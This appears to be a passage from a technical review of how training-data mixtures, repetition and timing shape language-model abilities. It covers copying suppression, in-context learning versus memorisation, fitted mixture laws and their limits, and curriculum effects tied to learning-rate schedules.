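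HAPAX suppressed copying. Accuracy at repeating random sequences ended up 66% lower than in the ordinary model, and only one of 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect. After 5,000 training steps, copying accuracy was 93.5% with random omissions, 93.7% in the ordinary model and 13.3% with HAPAX.

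Şahin and colleagues then gave the models 34 tasks whose answers cannot simply be copied, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing other countries paired with theirs. The HAPAX model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. In some tasks, though, the correct answer appeared among the examples in the prompt. When the team excluded such examples, the HAPAX model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%, so part of the ordinary model's success had come from copying answers.

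A model can therefore lose most of its copying ability and keep other in-context learning, which narrows what the repeated-text results imply. Hernandez and colleagues found that their damaged models gained less from a long context, but Şahin and colleagues show that this kind of measure mostly reflects copying. The prefix-matching score can also be misleading. Of the ten highest-scoring heads in the HAPAX model, six made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model.

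A stricter version of HAPAX also left out tokens that completed a similar pair, which removed 52.5% of tokens. When the prompt excluded the correct answers, the original version beat the ordinary model on 26 of the 28 tasks where they differed significantly, and the stricter version did so on 16 of 26. The best dose of suppression may therefore be intermediate. But the stricter version also discards tokens useful for learning other things, and three doses with one main seed are not enough to establish a peak. Accuracy was also low on many tasks, including about 5% on translation.

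### A peak made from two monotonic curves

The competition between memorising and in-context learning is easier to measure when a model can solve the same task either way. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) used such a task, built from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence showed eight characters with their labels, then one more for the model to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels in its weights. Often the sequence also contained a matching character whose label the model could copy.

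Two tests separated the strategies. One used new characters with randomly assigned labels, so the model had to use the sequence. The other used familiar characters with no match in the sequence, so the model had to use its weights.

Chan and colleagues varied how unevenly 12,800 character classes appeared in training. They made the frequency of the k-th most common class proportional to 1/k^α, where α is the Zipf exponent. At α = 0, all classes are equally common, and the top ten account for 0.08% of the examples. At α = 1 they account for 29%, and at α = 2 about 94%.

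When all classes were equally common, the models learned in context but memorised none of them. As the exponent increased, in-context learning declined and memory for the ten most common classes improved. Both were high only near an exponent of 1, which is roughly the value for words in natural languages. The models did not memorise the rarer classes at any exponent.

Neither ability peaks at an exponent of 1. The peak comes from combining two opposing trends, as with the recommended share of code. Chan and colleagues say that the best exponent may differ in another training setup.

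Memory for the common classes dropped at an exponent of 3. At that exponent, three classes make up 97% of the data, so most of the ten most common classes are rare. The reversal is real but has little to do with competition between the two strategies.

### In-context learning that fades

The best exponent also depends on when training stops. Chan and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar setup run for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded as the models came to rely on memorised labels. The training loss kept falling the whole time, so it did not show the decline. In-context learning therefore has a peaked curve when the dose is the length of training, even on data chosen to encourage it.

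An exponent of 1 delayed the peak and slowed the decline, while an exponent of 2 prevented in-context learning from appearing. More classes also slowed the decline.

The number of different images per class had a non-monotonic effect on peak in-context learning. Going from 10 to 15 to 20 images raised the peak, but 160 lowered it. With the same total number of images, 12,800 classes of 20 worked better than 1,600 classes of 160. Singh and colleagues used two seeds and saw no qualitative differences between them.

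Penalising large weights stopped in-context learning from fading, at least for the length of the training runs. The strength of the penalty also has an optimum, since in-context learning faded again when the penalty was too strong.

Singh and colleagues' evidence for competition is more direct than that from the repeated-text experiments. Wider models lost less of their in-context learning. To check whether width simply helps in-context learning, the team also trained models on data that only one of the two strategies could solve. Width consistently helped memorising but not in-context learning, which suggests that it reduced the fading by providing more capacity for both strategies. Weight penalties on the layers thought to store facts also reduced the fading, while penalties on the attention layers did not. The team did not test language models, which may be protected by the large vocabulary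 and uneven word frequencies of natural text.

### How many different tasks a model needs

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model stops falling back on memorised answers once its training includes enough different tasks. Each prompt contained up to 16 worked examples of one linear regression problem with eight inputs. The model had to work out the hidden coefficients and predict the next answer. They trained the model on a fixed list of problems and tested it on new ones.

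A model that has memorised the training problems can compare the examples with each one and average the problems that fit. This is the best possible strategy on the training problems, but it fails on new ones. The alternative is ridge regression, a standard method that works on any problem of this kind.

With up to 64 problems in training, the models behaved as if they had memorised the list of problems. With more, their accuracy on new problems improved smoothly towards that of ridge regression. The effect of more training data per problem depended on the number of problems. With 1,024 to 16,384 problems, more data made the models behave more as if they had memorised the list and less like ridge regression. With 32,768 or more, it had the opposite effect.

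Below the threshold, models first moved towards ridge regression during training and then away from it, much like the fading that Singh and colleagues observed. In a smaller model, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 problems. Larger models needed more variety, presumably because they can memorise more problems, although the threshold stopped rising beyond a certain width. A set of tasks that is varied enough for a small proxy to generalise could therefore be too narrow for the full-sized model. With the planted biographies, by contrast, larger models had lower thresholds.

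It is still unclear whether models above the threshold would eventually memorise as well. Raventós and colleagues trained for four times as long and found the threshold in the same place. But *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that models above the threshold keep moving closer to the memorising solution, in some cases faster than they approach the general one. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes a critical diversity beyond which a model never memorises, and estimates it from how steeply the time to memorise grows. As with the biographies, it is hard to tell from a finite run whether a model will never memorise or just hasn't done so yet.

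*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the threshold also appears when the training problems share structure, and that its position does not depend on the choice of test problems.

But the number of tasks may be the wrong measure of dose if the tasks are all alike. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) represented each problem as a point on a sphere and drew the training problems from a circular region around one pole. Models solved problems from the opposite side only when the region extended about 120 degrees from the pole, and this angle was almost the same for any number of dimensions.

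## Formulas fitted to many mixtures

A pretraining mixture can have a dozen or more sources, and a developer can't test every combination. Seven sources in steps of ten percentage points allow 8,008 mixtures. Instead, the developer can do a few dozen or a few hundred small runs, fit a formula called a mixture law to their losses, and use it to predict the losses of the other mixtures. Some formulas can't change direction, so they can't represent a non-monotonic curve whatever data the developer fits them to.

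### How a mixture law is made

The procedure has three steps:

1. Train proxy runs on different mixtures and record each model's loss on unseen text from every source.
2. Choose a formula for loss in terms of the shares, and adjust its constants until it matches the recorded losses.
3. Find the shares with the lowest predicted loss, usually averaged over several kinds of text.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, first trained models with 70 million and 160 million parameters on five mixtures of GitHub code and web pages, with code making up 25 to 75% of each mixture. After they subtracted a constant from the loss on each source, the logarithm of the remainder fell in a straight line as that source's share grew.

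They then added books as a third source and trained on 32 mixtures. They fitted four formulas to 24 of these and tested them on the other eight. Two formulas predicted all three losses well, and they kept the one with fewer constants. Its average error on the unseen mixtures was 0.037 for code, 0.007 for books and 0.008 for web pages. Always guessing the middle of the observed range gave errors of 0.876, 0.133 and 0.105.

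To reach larger scales, the team extrapolates the loss of each small run to longer training and bigger models, then fits the mixture law to the extrapolated losses. For a billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the mixture they chose did about as well as the default mixture did with 48% more training steps.

### The exponential law

The formula that Ye and colleagues chose is

L_i = c_i + k_i × exp(t_i1 × r_1 + t_i2 × r_2 + … + t_iM × r_M)

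where L_i is the loss on text from source i, r_j is the share of source j in the training data, and M is the number of sources. The constant c_i is the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and k_i, normally positive, sets the size of the rest. Each t_ij describes the effect of source j on the loss for source i, and is negative if source j helps.

Suppose a developer moves in a straight line from one mixture to another, for example by replacing web text with code one percentage point at a time. Every share changes at a constant rate, so the sum inside the brackets does too, and its exponential can only rise or only fall. Under this law, the loss on a single source therefore can't switch between rising and falling along any straight path between mixtures.

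The total loss over several sources can fall and then rise as the share of one source grows. For example, suppose r is the share of code and, leaving out the constants, the loss on code contributes exp(−3r) and the loss on web text contributes 0.2 × exp(2r). The total then falls until r is about 0.4 and rises after that.

| Share of code (r) | Code loss | Web loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
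| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.48 | 1.53 |

The two slopes cancel at the minimum, so 3 × exp(−3r) = 0.4 × exp(2r). This gives exp(5r) = 7.5, and r is about 0.40.

Ye and colleagues wanted a law in which the total loss could both fall and rise as the mixture changes. They argued that if it moved in only one direction, the best mixture would consist of a single source, which contradicts practice. When test text doesn't correspond to any training source, they treat it as a blend of hidden domains, each with its own exponential, and estimate the blend along with the law's other parameters. The law can then fit a U-shaped loss on varied text, like the one for rephrased web pages.

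The formula can't fit the U-shaped curve that comes from repeating a scarce source, where loss on that source's kind of text falls and then rises. The three-source experiment would not have revealed this problem because the team excluded any mixture that would have used up all the text from a source.

### Laws based on powers of the share

Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BiMix*, use a simpler formula:

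L_i = (A_i / r_i^α_i) × (B_i / s^β_i + C_i)

Here s is the number of training steps, r_i is again the share of source i, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The shares of the other sources don't appear, so the loss on a source depends only on its own share and the length of training. Increasing the share always lowers the loss, and by the same proportion however long training lasts. With α = 0.1, doubling a share lowers the loss by 7%, whether from 1 to 2% or from 40 to 80%.

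At a share of zero, the formula gives an infinite loss, so it can't predict the result of leaving a source out. Elsewhere it predicted extrapolated losses accurately, with an average relative error below 0.2%. But Ge and colleagues plot the fit for only six mixtures per dataset, with up to 20 measurements during each run. That tests the effect of training length much more thoroughly than the effect of the share.

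Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, include model size as well. Their additive law is

L = E + 1 / (C_1 × h_1^γ_1 + … + C_k × h_k^γ_k) + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the loss on some chosen target text, h_i is the share of source i, k is the number of sources, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains at any scale. Each C_i sets how much source i helps on the target, and γ_i sets how its contribution changes with its share. A, B, α and β describe the benefit of larger models and longer training.

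Under this law, even the loss on a single target can be non-monotonic in a source's share of the mixture. With two sources, both C's equal to 1 and both γ's equal to 0.5, the fraction is 1 if either source makes up the whole mixture and 0.71 at an even split. The formula can approximate a threshold if a γ is well above 1. With γ = 8, a source that makes up half the mixture contributes only 0.4% of what it would contribute alone.

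The additive law keeps the mixture separate from N and D, so the best mixture is the same at every scale. The joint law removes this restriction by replacing A and B with

A_h = (a_1 × h_1 + … + a_k × h_k)^p

B_h = (b_1 × h_1 + … + b_k × h_k)^q

where the a's, b's, p and q are further fitted constants. The benefit of a larger model or longer training then depends on the mixture, and the best mixture can shift with scale. For seven sources, the joint law has 33 constants and the additive law has 19.

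Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters and tested them on models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The joint law contains the additive one as a special case, so it can always fit the small models at least as well. On the large models, it was more accurate for scientific papers but less accurate for books, GitHub code and two collections of web text. For GitHub, its error was 2.5%, compared with 1.2% for the additive law. The small runs used about four times as much compute as the single 7-billion-parameter run, so the method saves compute only if the developer reuses the law or trains a much larger model.

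### Why convex laws miss thresholds

A curve is convex if its slope never decreases from left to right. The exponential law is convex as long as the k's are positive, and BiMix is convex too. Any weighted sum of such losses is also convex, because adding convex curves gives another convex curve. A convex curve can turn only once, from falling to rising, so it can't have a peak in the middle or two separate low points.

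A convex curve can't have a threshold either, because its slope never decreases. When a loss stays flat and then drops, its slope falls from zero to strongly negative. Suppose the true loss is 2.0 at shares of 0 and 20%, and 1.0 at 40 and 60%. The closest convex curve, by least squares, passes through 2.17, 1.67, 1.17 and 1.00 at those shares. It predicts that the first 20 percentage points lower the loss by 0.5, but they don't lower it at all. A developer who relied on this curve for something like the planted biographies could choose a share at which the model learns none of them.

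The additive law isn't always convex, but any threshold it produces stays at the same share for every model size. The critical share for the biographies, however, fell as models grew.

### Why the sources affect one another

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, derive a law from two assumptions. The first is that all domains share common skills, such as basic grammar, while each has its own long list of rarer ones. The second is that domains compete for a model's limited capacity, as the biographies did with web text. Because a domain's rarer skills vary in frequency, the model gains or loses them gradually as that domain's share changes.

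Competition alone leads to a false prediction. If a developer cares equally about code and books, the best training mixture should be half code and half books, because training then minimises exactly the average the developer will measure. In practice, the best training mixture often differs from the target mixture. Dai and Zheng explain the difference by noise, since a model learns a skill imperfectly if it sees few examples of it. Their formula is

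L_i = c_i × x_i^(−b_i) + A_i × (D × h_i)^(−a_i) + E_i

where x_i is the capacity that goes to domain i, D × h_i is the number of training tokens from that domain, E_i is the loss that remains, and the other symbols are constants. The first term is the loss from skills the model never learns, and the second is the loss from noise. The noise term shifts the best mixture towards domains that are harder to learn.

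As a result, loss on a domain can change direction even when the domain's share stays constant. If all domains are equally difficult and b = 1, each domain gets capacity in proportion to the square root of its share. A mixture of half code and half books then gives code 50% of the capacity. If legal text replaces half of the books, code gets only 41%, and its loss from unlearned skills rises by 21%. Once legal text has replaced all the books, code gets 50% again. The loss on code therefore rises and then falls, a curve that the exponential law can't produce.

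Dai and Zheng compared the laws on 64 models with a billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture of 17 domains. They fitted the laws to some of the models and predicted the losses of the others.

| Law | Mean relative error | Mean absolute error | Fitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity and noise | 1.53% | 0.034 | 85 |
| Capacity only | 2.06% | 0.051 | 51 |
| Additive | 2.21% | 0.052 | 595 |
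| BiMix | 2.96% | 0.144 | 34 |
| Exponential | 6.99% | 0.059 | 323 |

The capacity-and-noise law has the lowest relative and absolute error, but the order of the other laws depends on the measure. The exponential law has by far the highest relative error, while its absolute error is close to the additive law's. Its errors are probably largest on domains where the loss is low. The additive law has 35 constants for each domain, which is a lot to estimate from fewer than 64 mixtures.

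The law extrapolated well in two tests. In one, Dai and Zheng fitted it to models with 122 million parameters and used it to choose a mixture for a model with a billion parameters. That mixture performed as well as one chosen with the additive law, which Shukor and colleagues had fitted to much larger runs.

### The best mixture shifts with model size

*AutoScale* (2024) had already confirmed that the best mixture depends on the scale of training. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, studied the direction of the shift. Their law, CAMEL, also starts from competition for capacity:

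L = C + K_1 / (w_1^α_1 × M^β_1) + … + K_k / (w_k^α_k × M^β_k)

Here M is the model size, and w_i is the weight of hidden domain i, which depends on the shares of all the sources. The remaining symbols are constants. As M grows, the terms with a large β shrink fastest, so the best mixture moves towards the domains whose terms are still large.

The team compared small, medium and large models using a fixed mixture of mathematics and knowledge-rich text. The improvement from small to large was 2.4 times the improvement from small to medium for mathematics, and 4.3 times for knowledge. Most of the gain in knowledge therefore came between the medium and large models. Accordingly, CAMEL recommends a larger share of knowledge data and smaller shares of mathematics and code as model size increases.

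This is compatible with the biography experiments, in which larger models needed a smaller share to learn the facts. As models grow, the smallest share that has any effect can fall while the best share rises. A small model may be better off without facts it can't store, whereas a large one can keep learning more of them.

The team fitted CAMEL to models with up to 7 billion parameters, of which 150 million are active for any one token, and used it to choose a mixture for a model with 55 billion parameters and 1.2 billion active. This is one of the few tests that measure skills at a much larger scale. A second formula predicts accuracy on each benchmark from the losses on more than 200 sets of text. On a weighted average of seven benchmarks, the scores were:

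| How the mixture was chosen | Average | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | 0.532 | 0.372 | 0.451 |
| Shukor and colleagues' laws | 0.526 | 0.399 | 0.421 |
| Exponential law | 0.519 | 0.393 | 0.353 |
| Best on small models | 0.514 | 0.336 | 0.450 |
| Designed by hand | 0.496 | 0.325 | 0.354 |

All three mixture laws beat the hand-designed mixture on average, even though the team had picked that mixture as the best of many by testing them on the large model itself. CAMEL's lead over the next law is much less convincing. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a lead of three percentage points there is five problems.

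CAMEL is also an approximation that holds only near a reference mixture. Its derivation assumes that the weights of the hidden domains change very little between mixtures, so there is no reason to trust it across a threshold.

### Choosing which mixtures to test

Most teams choose their proxy mixtures at random or from an even grid. Mao and Du apply methods from the statistics of recipes to do better. They reanalysed 512 proxy models with a million parameters each, trained on random mixtures of 17 sources, and fitted the formula

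loss = sum of β_i × x_i + sum of β_ij × x_i × x_j

where x_i is the share of source i and the second sum covers every pair of sources. A negative β_ij means that two sources do better together than their separate effects would suggest. For a mixture of two sources, the curve is a parabola, which turns at most once.

The four strongest pairings all involved web text. The coefficient for web text paired with arXiv papers was −2.62, so an even split of the two has a predicted loss 0.66 lower than the average of the two pure sources. When Mao and Du considered sources one at a time, arXiv papers looked unhelpful. Including the pairs raised the rank correlation for the predicted ranking of 64 billion-parameter models from 0.88 to 0.975.

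The coefficients for single sources are harder to interpret. Random mixtures of 17 sources are rarely close to a single source, so these coefficients are extrapolations, and Mao and Du warn against taking them as predictions for pure sources. For example, the lowest coefficient belonged to a collection of company emails, which as a prediction would mean that email alone is the best training text.

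They then searched for the set of mixtures that would make the formula's predictions most precise. In the resulting design, nearly every share is 0, 50 or 100%. In a simulation, about 350 runs using this design ranked mixtures as well as the original 512 runs.

But the simulated losses came from the fitted parabolas, so the saving depends on the true curves having that shape. A parabola can pass exactly through any three points, so with doses of only 0, 50 and 100%, a threshold at 30% or a narrow optimum at 10% could look like an ordinary parabola. Mao and Du acknowledge that their formula may be too restrictive if threshold effects are strong. A developer could use some of the saved runs to test intermediate shares, especially for sources that will make up only a few percent of the real mixture.

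Developers also have to choose the sizes of their proxy models. In CAMEL, Li and colleagues compared five ways to divide a fixed budget among model sizes. They got the lowest prediction error by concentrating runs at the smallest and largest sizes, with fewer in between.

### Estimates from existing models

In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) avoided most of the training compute by fitting a law to 52 open models whose mixtures are public. The models have 70 million to 20 billion parameters, and the team tested them on 11 benchmarks. In their law, each kind of data changes how quickly loss on a benchmark falls as the total amount of data grows.

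Taking the mixture into account improved predictions most on programming. On HumanEval, the new law explained 92% of the variation between models not used in fitting, compared with 41% for a formula based only on model size and total data. In one family of models, the exponent for data on HumanEval was 0.45 with the full mixture and 0.18 without code. Doubling the data reduces the part of the loss that depends on data by 27% with the full mixture and by 12% without code.

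The individual estimates are less reliable. For HumanEval, a programming test, the coefficient was 1.34 for mathematics and only 0.47 for code. Developers tend to vary code and mathematics together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Hamidieh and colleagues note that the mixtures vary along only a few independent directions and describe the coefficients as associations.

They also estimate a bonus for combining two kinds of data, which is largest for code with science and code with mathematics. The formula largely fixes the shape of this effect in advance, because the bonus depends on the logarithm of the smaller source's token count. In a run of a trillion tokens, a smaller source with a 1% share gives about 85% of the bonus it would give at 50%. A large coefficient is therefore evidence that the pair is associated with better scores, but it does little to show how much of each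 source to use.

To test their estimates, the team trained models on mixtures that the law predicted would be best and worst, and the models ranked as predicted. That supports the overall direction of the effects, but testing the shape of the curve between those mixtures would require intermediate doses.

### When the proxy repeats less than the real run

All these laws can fail when a source is scarce, as the Wikipedia experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows most clearly. They trained models of five sizes for five lengths of time, raising or lowering the Wikipedia share in steps of five percentage points until loss on unseen Wikipedia articles formed a U-shaped curve or they reached the end of the range. The table gives the Wikipedia share with the lowest loss. The last column shows the results when the Wikipedia collection was a sixteenth of its usual size.

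| Parameters | 234M tokens | 468M | 935M | 1.87B | 3.74B (target) | 234M, smaller collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30M | 100% | 95% | 90% | 75% | 75% | 20% |
| 124M | 100% | 75% | 60% | 45% | 35% | 15% |
| 345M | 95% | 65% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 757M | 90% | 60% | 35% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| 1.17B | 100% | 70% | 30% | 30% | 15% | 5% |

Judging by the shortest run, the best share of Wikipedia for the largest model is 100%, but the best share for the full run is 15%, which gives the error of 0.85 mentioned earlier. The estimate is too high because the shortest run's 234 million tokens amount to only two passes over Wikipedia, which does little harm. In the full run, a 100% share would require 32 passes.

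Shrinking the collection along with the run corrects this. At a 15% share, the full run includes 561 million Wikipedia tokens, which is 4.8 passes over the collection of 117 million. A run one sixteenth as long includes 35 million, or 0.3 passes. If the developer also keeps only a sixteenth of the articles, about 7.3 million tokens, those 35 million tokens again make 4.8 passes. The general identity is

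(T/S × h) / (n/S) = (T × h) / n

where T is the length of the full run, h the share, n the size of the scarce collection and S the factor by which the developer shrinks both. S cancels, so the number of passes is the same at every share.

With this correction, the best share predicted from the short run for the largest model was 5%, an error of 0.10. The correction also reduced the error for biomedical abstracts, from 0.70 to 0.15. The developers of the model MiniMax-01 had used the same procedure earlier, but Zhou and colleagues were the first to isolate repetition as the reason it works.

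An error of 0.10 is still large when the best share is 0.15, because a developer would use only a third as much Wikipedia text as they should. For models with 124 million parameters or more, the corrected short runs always underestimated the best share of scarce text, probably because a model learns less from a smaller collection, even with the right number of passes. In a test with both scarce sources and a 757-million-parameter model, one corrected run predicted a best combined share of 15%, but the actual best was 35%. Loss was 2.85 with the predicted mixture and 2.77 with the best one. Adding a second corrected run, twice as long, was enough to find the best mixture.

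The correction made the prediction worse for the smallest model, which does best with about 24 passes over the full collection. A sixteenth of the articles gives it too little distinct text to learn from. The correction also loses its advantage if a developer can run longer proxies. For the largest model, extrapolating from three or four proxy lengths gave errors of 0.05 and 0.01 without the correction, compared with 0.22 and 0.11 with it. But for each mixture tested, running four lengths takes 94% as many tokens as the full run, while one short run takes 6%.

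Zhou and colleagues used one seed for most runs. When they repeated ten of these runs with three seeds each, loss varied by at most 0.0085. That is far too little to explain a shift in the optimal share from 100% to 15%, but it could affect the exact optimum. For Wikipedia text and the largest model, shares of 15% and 20% were statistically indistinguishable.

A mixture law can also include repetition directly. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports that conventional scaling laws work well on unrepeated data but have a critical limitation when data repeats. Sedova and colleagues replace the number of tokens with an effective amount of data, in which each further repetition counts for less, and add a penalty proportional to the share of the scarce source:

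L = E + A / D_eff^α + γ × h

Here D_eff is the effective amount of data, h is the scarce source's share, and E, A, α and γ are constants. Raising the share at first adds enough effective data to lower the loss. Once further repetitions add little, the penalty outweighs the gain and the loss rises. The formula can therefore fit a U-shaped loss curve on text like the scarce source's.

### How far to trust the predictions

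A law can have a small percentage error without capturing the effect of the mixture. In the three-source experiment by Ye and colleagues, loss on web pages was between about 3.0 and 3.3 for every mixture, so guessing the middle of that range each time gives an error of only about 3%. The exponential law's error there was about 0.3%, which is good evidence that it works. An error of 2 or 3% on other data is hard to judge without a similar baseline.

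The evidence also covers only the range of shares that a team samples. Shukor and colleagues kept every share above a minimum, such as 10%. With seven sources, that minimum allows no share above 40%, and the fit includes no mixtures in which a source is at 1% or removed. In their survey of data mixing, Chen and colleagues add that good mixtures often don't transfer to other data, models or test sets.

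Mixture laws predict average loss well within the sampled range. The evidence on individual skills is weaker, because most teams fit only loss, and the benchmark differences between competing laws are small. The laws provide no evidence about behaviours that a team doesn't measure, such as how easily a model produces toxic text after steering. In the 4chan experiment, loss on web text hardly changed while toxicity after steering fell sharply, so a law fitted to that loss would not have predicted the improvement.

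## Experiments that vary when the data is shown

Mixture laws usually assign each source one share for the whole run, so they make the same prediction for runs that use the same data at different times. A developer with 10 billion tokens of code for a 100-billion-token run can make code 10% of every batch, half of the first fifth of training, or all of the last tenth. Code is 10% of the total in each case, but the resulting models can differ, so the dose includes timing as well as total share.

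A curriculum is any planned order of training data. Mid-training is a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning in which developers raise the share of specialised text, such as mathematics or code, but keep some general text in the mixture. Keeping general text is a form of replay, which means continuing to train on earlier data in a later stage so that the model doesn't forget it.

### How much old text to replay

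A model loses general ability if it replays too little of its earlier training data, but replaying too much leaves little room for new material. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, looked for the balance in the open model OLMo-2 7B. They took the model from the end of its pretraining on web text and trained it further on mixtures of web text and mathematics in varying shares.

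Their first measurement needs no further training. They calculate how a batch of the mixture would change the model's weights, then find the smallest step in that direction that raises the loss on some other text. The "relative critical sharpness" is 2 divided by that step size, so a high value means that even a small step raises the loss on that text.

When the mixture was mostly mathematics, sharpness was about ten times higher for web text than for the other tasks, but it fell as the web share increased. As the web share approached 100%, sharpness rose for mathematics and for the general knowledge test MMLU. The curves crossed at a web share of about 0.7, which allows the largest step without harming any task.

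The team then trained the model on a billion tokens at different web shares and learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each update). Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was usually highest with little web text and a high learning rate. MMLU accuracy was best preserved with more web text and a lower learning rate. Kalra and colleagues judged a web share of about 0.6 to be the best balance. Like the recommended share of code, this is a compromise between two opposing trends.

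The researchers also measured sharpness for the full mixture that OLMo-2's developers used in mid-training, which includes encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and instructions. The curves crossed near a share of 0.6, while the developers had used 0.47. The prediction that 0.6 would give a better model is untested, because the researchers did not train on this mixture at both shares and compare accuracy.

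### Forgetting and the learning rate

An experiment that isolates timing has to hold the amount of data constant. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) trained models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens. Of these tokens, 5 billion came from a blend containing 30% code, and the rest contained no GitHub code. They put the blend in a different tenth of each run and measured loss on unseen text of the same kind.

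Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, and the best position for the blend depended on how it fell. When the rate fell steadily to zero, the last tenth of the run was best. When it dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the run, the best position was before the drop, and putting the blend at the end was worse. The dose-response curve can therefore change direction when the dose is the timing of the data.

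Bergsma and colleagues explain this by forgetting. They tested each finished model on its own training batches, in their original order. It did about as well on the earliest batches as on text it had never seen. The common optimizer AdamW shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, so the contribution of step i to the final weights is

c_i = η_i × λ × (1 − η_(i+1) × λ) × … × (1 − η_T × λ)

where η_i is the learning rate at step i, λ is the strength of the shrinking and T is the last step. Suppose η × λ is constant at 0.0001 for 100,000 steps. An update from halfway through then has only 0.7% of the weight of the last one. But if the learning rate suddenly drops to 1% of its peak, an update just after the drop counts for about a hundredth as much as one just before it.

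An early update also loses value because the rest of the model changes around it. Bergsma and colleagues therefore use c^p × t^m to predict how well the model retains a batch, where t is the fraction of training completed and p and m are fitted constants. If the learning rate falls to zero, so does c, and the best position is slightly before the end. *Straight to Zero* (2025) also found that models trained this way best fit the batches shown slightly before the end. When Bergsma and colleagues continued pretraining a 3.9-billion-parameter model, placing the best data in the middle of the added stage worked better than placing it at the end, at all three peak learning rates they tried.

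The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) separates timing from learning rate more directly. It compares two learning rate schedules, each with and without extra curated data in the last 10% of training. One keeps the learning rate constant until that point and then lowers it. The other follows a cosine curve, which has already lowered the rate to about 12% of its peak by then. With the first schedule, the extra data raised the average score to 38.10, the best of the four runs, but with the cosine schedule it lowered the score slightly. The small drop could be noise, but the comparison doesn't support a general rule of saving the best data for last. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) recommends choosing the data schedule and the learning rate schedule jointly.

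In-context learning can fade over time even when the data that produced it stays in the mixture, so forgetting is not the only way a model can lose an ability.

### The best share depends on the starting time

In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) varied both the share of code in the mixture and when they added it. They trained models with 70 and 160 million parameters on 128 billion tokens, mostly web text. They added code after 12 to 105 billion tokens, and it made up 10 to 80% of the text from then on.

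An 80% share of code gave the lowest loss on code when the code started early. When it started at 105 billion tokens, an 80% share did substantially worse than 10%, even though it supplied about 18 billion tokens of code instead of 2 billion. Testing different shares at only one starting time could therefore lead a developer to the opposite conclusion from testing them at another.

A larger share of code didn't make up for a later start either. Loss on code got worse from the top of this table to the bottom, even though the number of code tokens rose. The last two columns can be calculated from the length of the run and its learning-rate schedule.

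| Tokens before code starts | Code share afterwards | Code tokens | Learning rate at the start, relative to peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 billion | 10% | 8.6 billion | 85% |
| 63 billion | 20% | 13.0 billion | 60% |
| 84 billion | 30% | 13.2 billion | 32% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that the model loses plasticity, meaning it becomes less able to adapt. But the learning rate was also falling, and in their mathematical sketch, lost plasticity is a factor that shrinks later updates, as a lower learning rate does. Repeating the sweep with a constant learning rate would help separate the two effects.

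A low learning rate explains why late code teaches the model less, but it doesn't explain why 80% code would be worse than 10%. The *Index SLM Technical Report* suggests, for its own result, that a model may need time to adapt after an abrupt change in the data and doesn't get enough when the learning rate is low. A larger change would require more adaptation.

Switching entirely to code also increased forgetting. The table gives losses for the 160-million-parameter models after the same fine-tuning on Python.

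| Training before fine-tuning | Loss on Python | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 2.314 | 5.254 |
| 20% code from 12.6 billion tokens | 2.134 | 5.079 |
| 100% code from 83 billion tokens | 2.219 | 5.369 |

The mixture did better on both measures with about half as much code. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should keep general text in the mixture. That is probably right, but the code also started much earlier in the mixed run, so this comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from replay.

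### Early data can change what later data teaches

In the experiments so far, later data has mostly erased a capability or failed to add one. Early data can also determine whether later training works at all. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using 100-million-parameter models and artificial arithmetic problems. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school.

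The team varied the share of pretraining data that used one rare setting, which appeared only in very simple problems. All the models then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for solving problems correctly. Half of those problems used the rare setting, and some needed up to 20 operations.

When the rare setting made up 0 or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to it. With 1%, the model could solve even the hardest problems in some of 128 attempts. The curve has a threshold somewhere between 10 million and 100 million tokens of rare-setting data in a 10-billion-token run. Ablating the reinforcement-learning data would make it look useless below the threshold and very useful above it.

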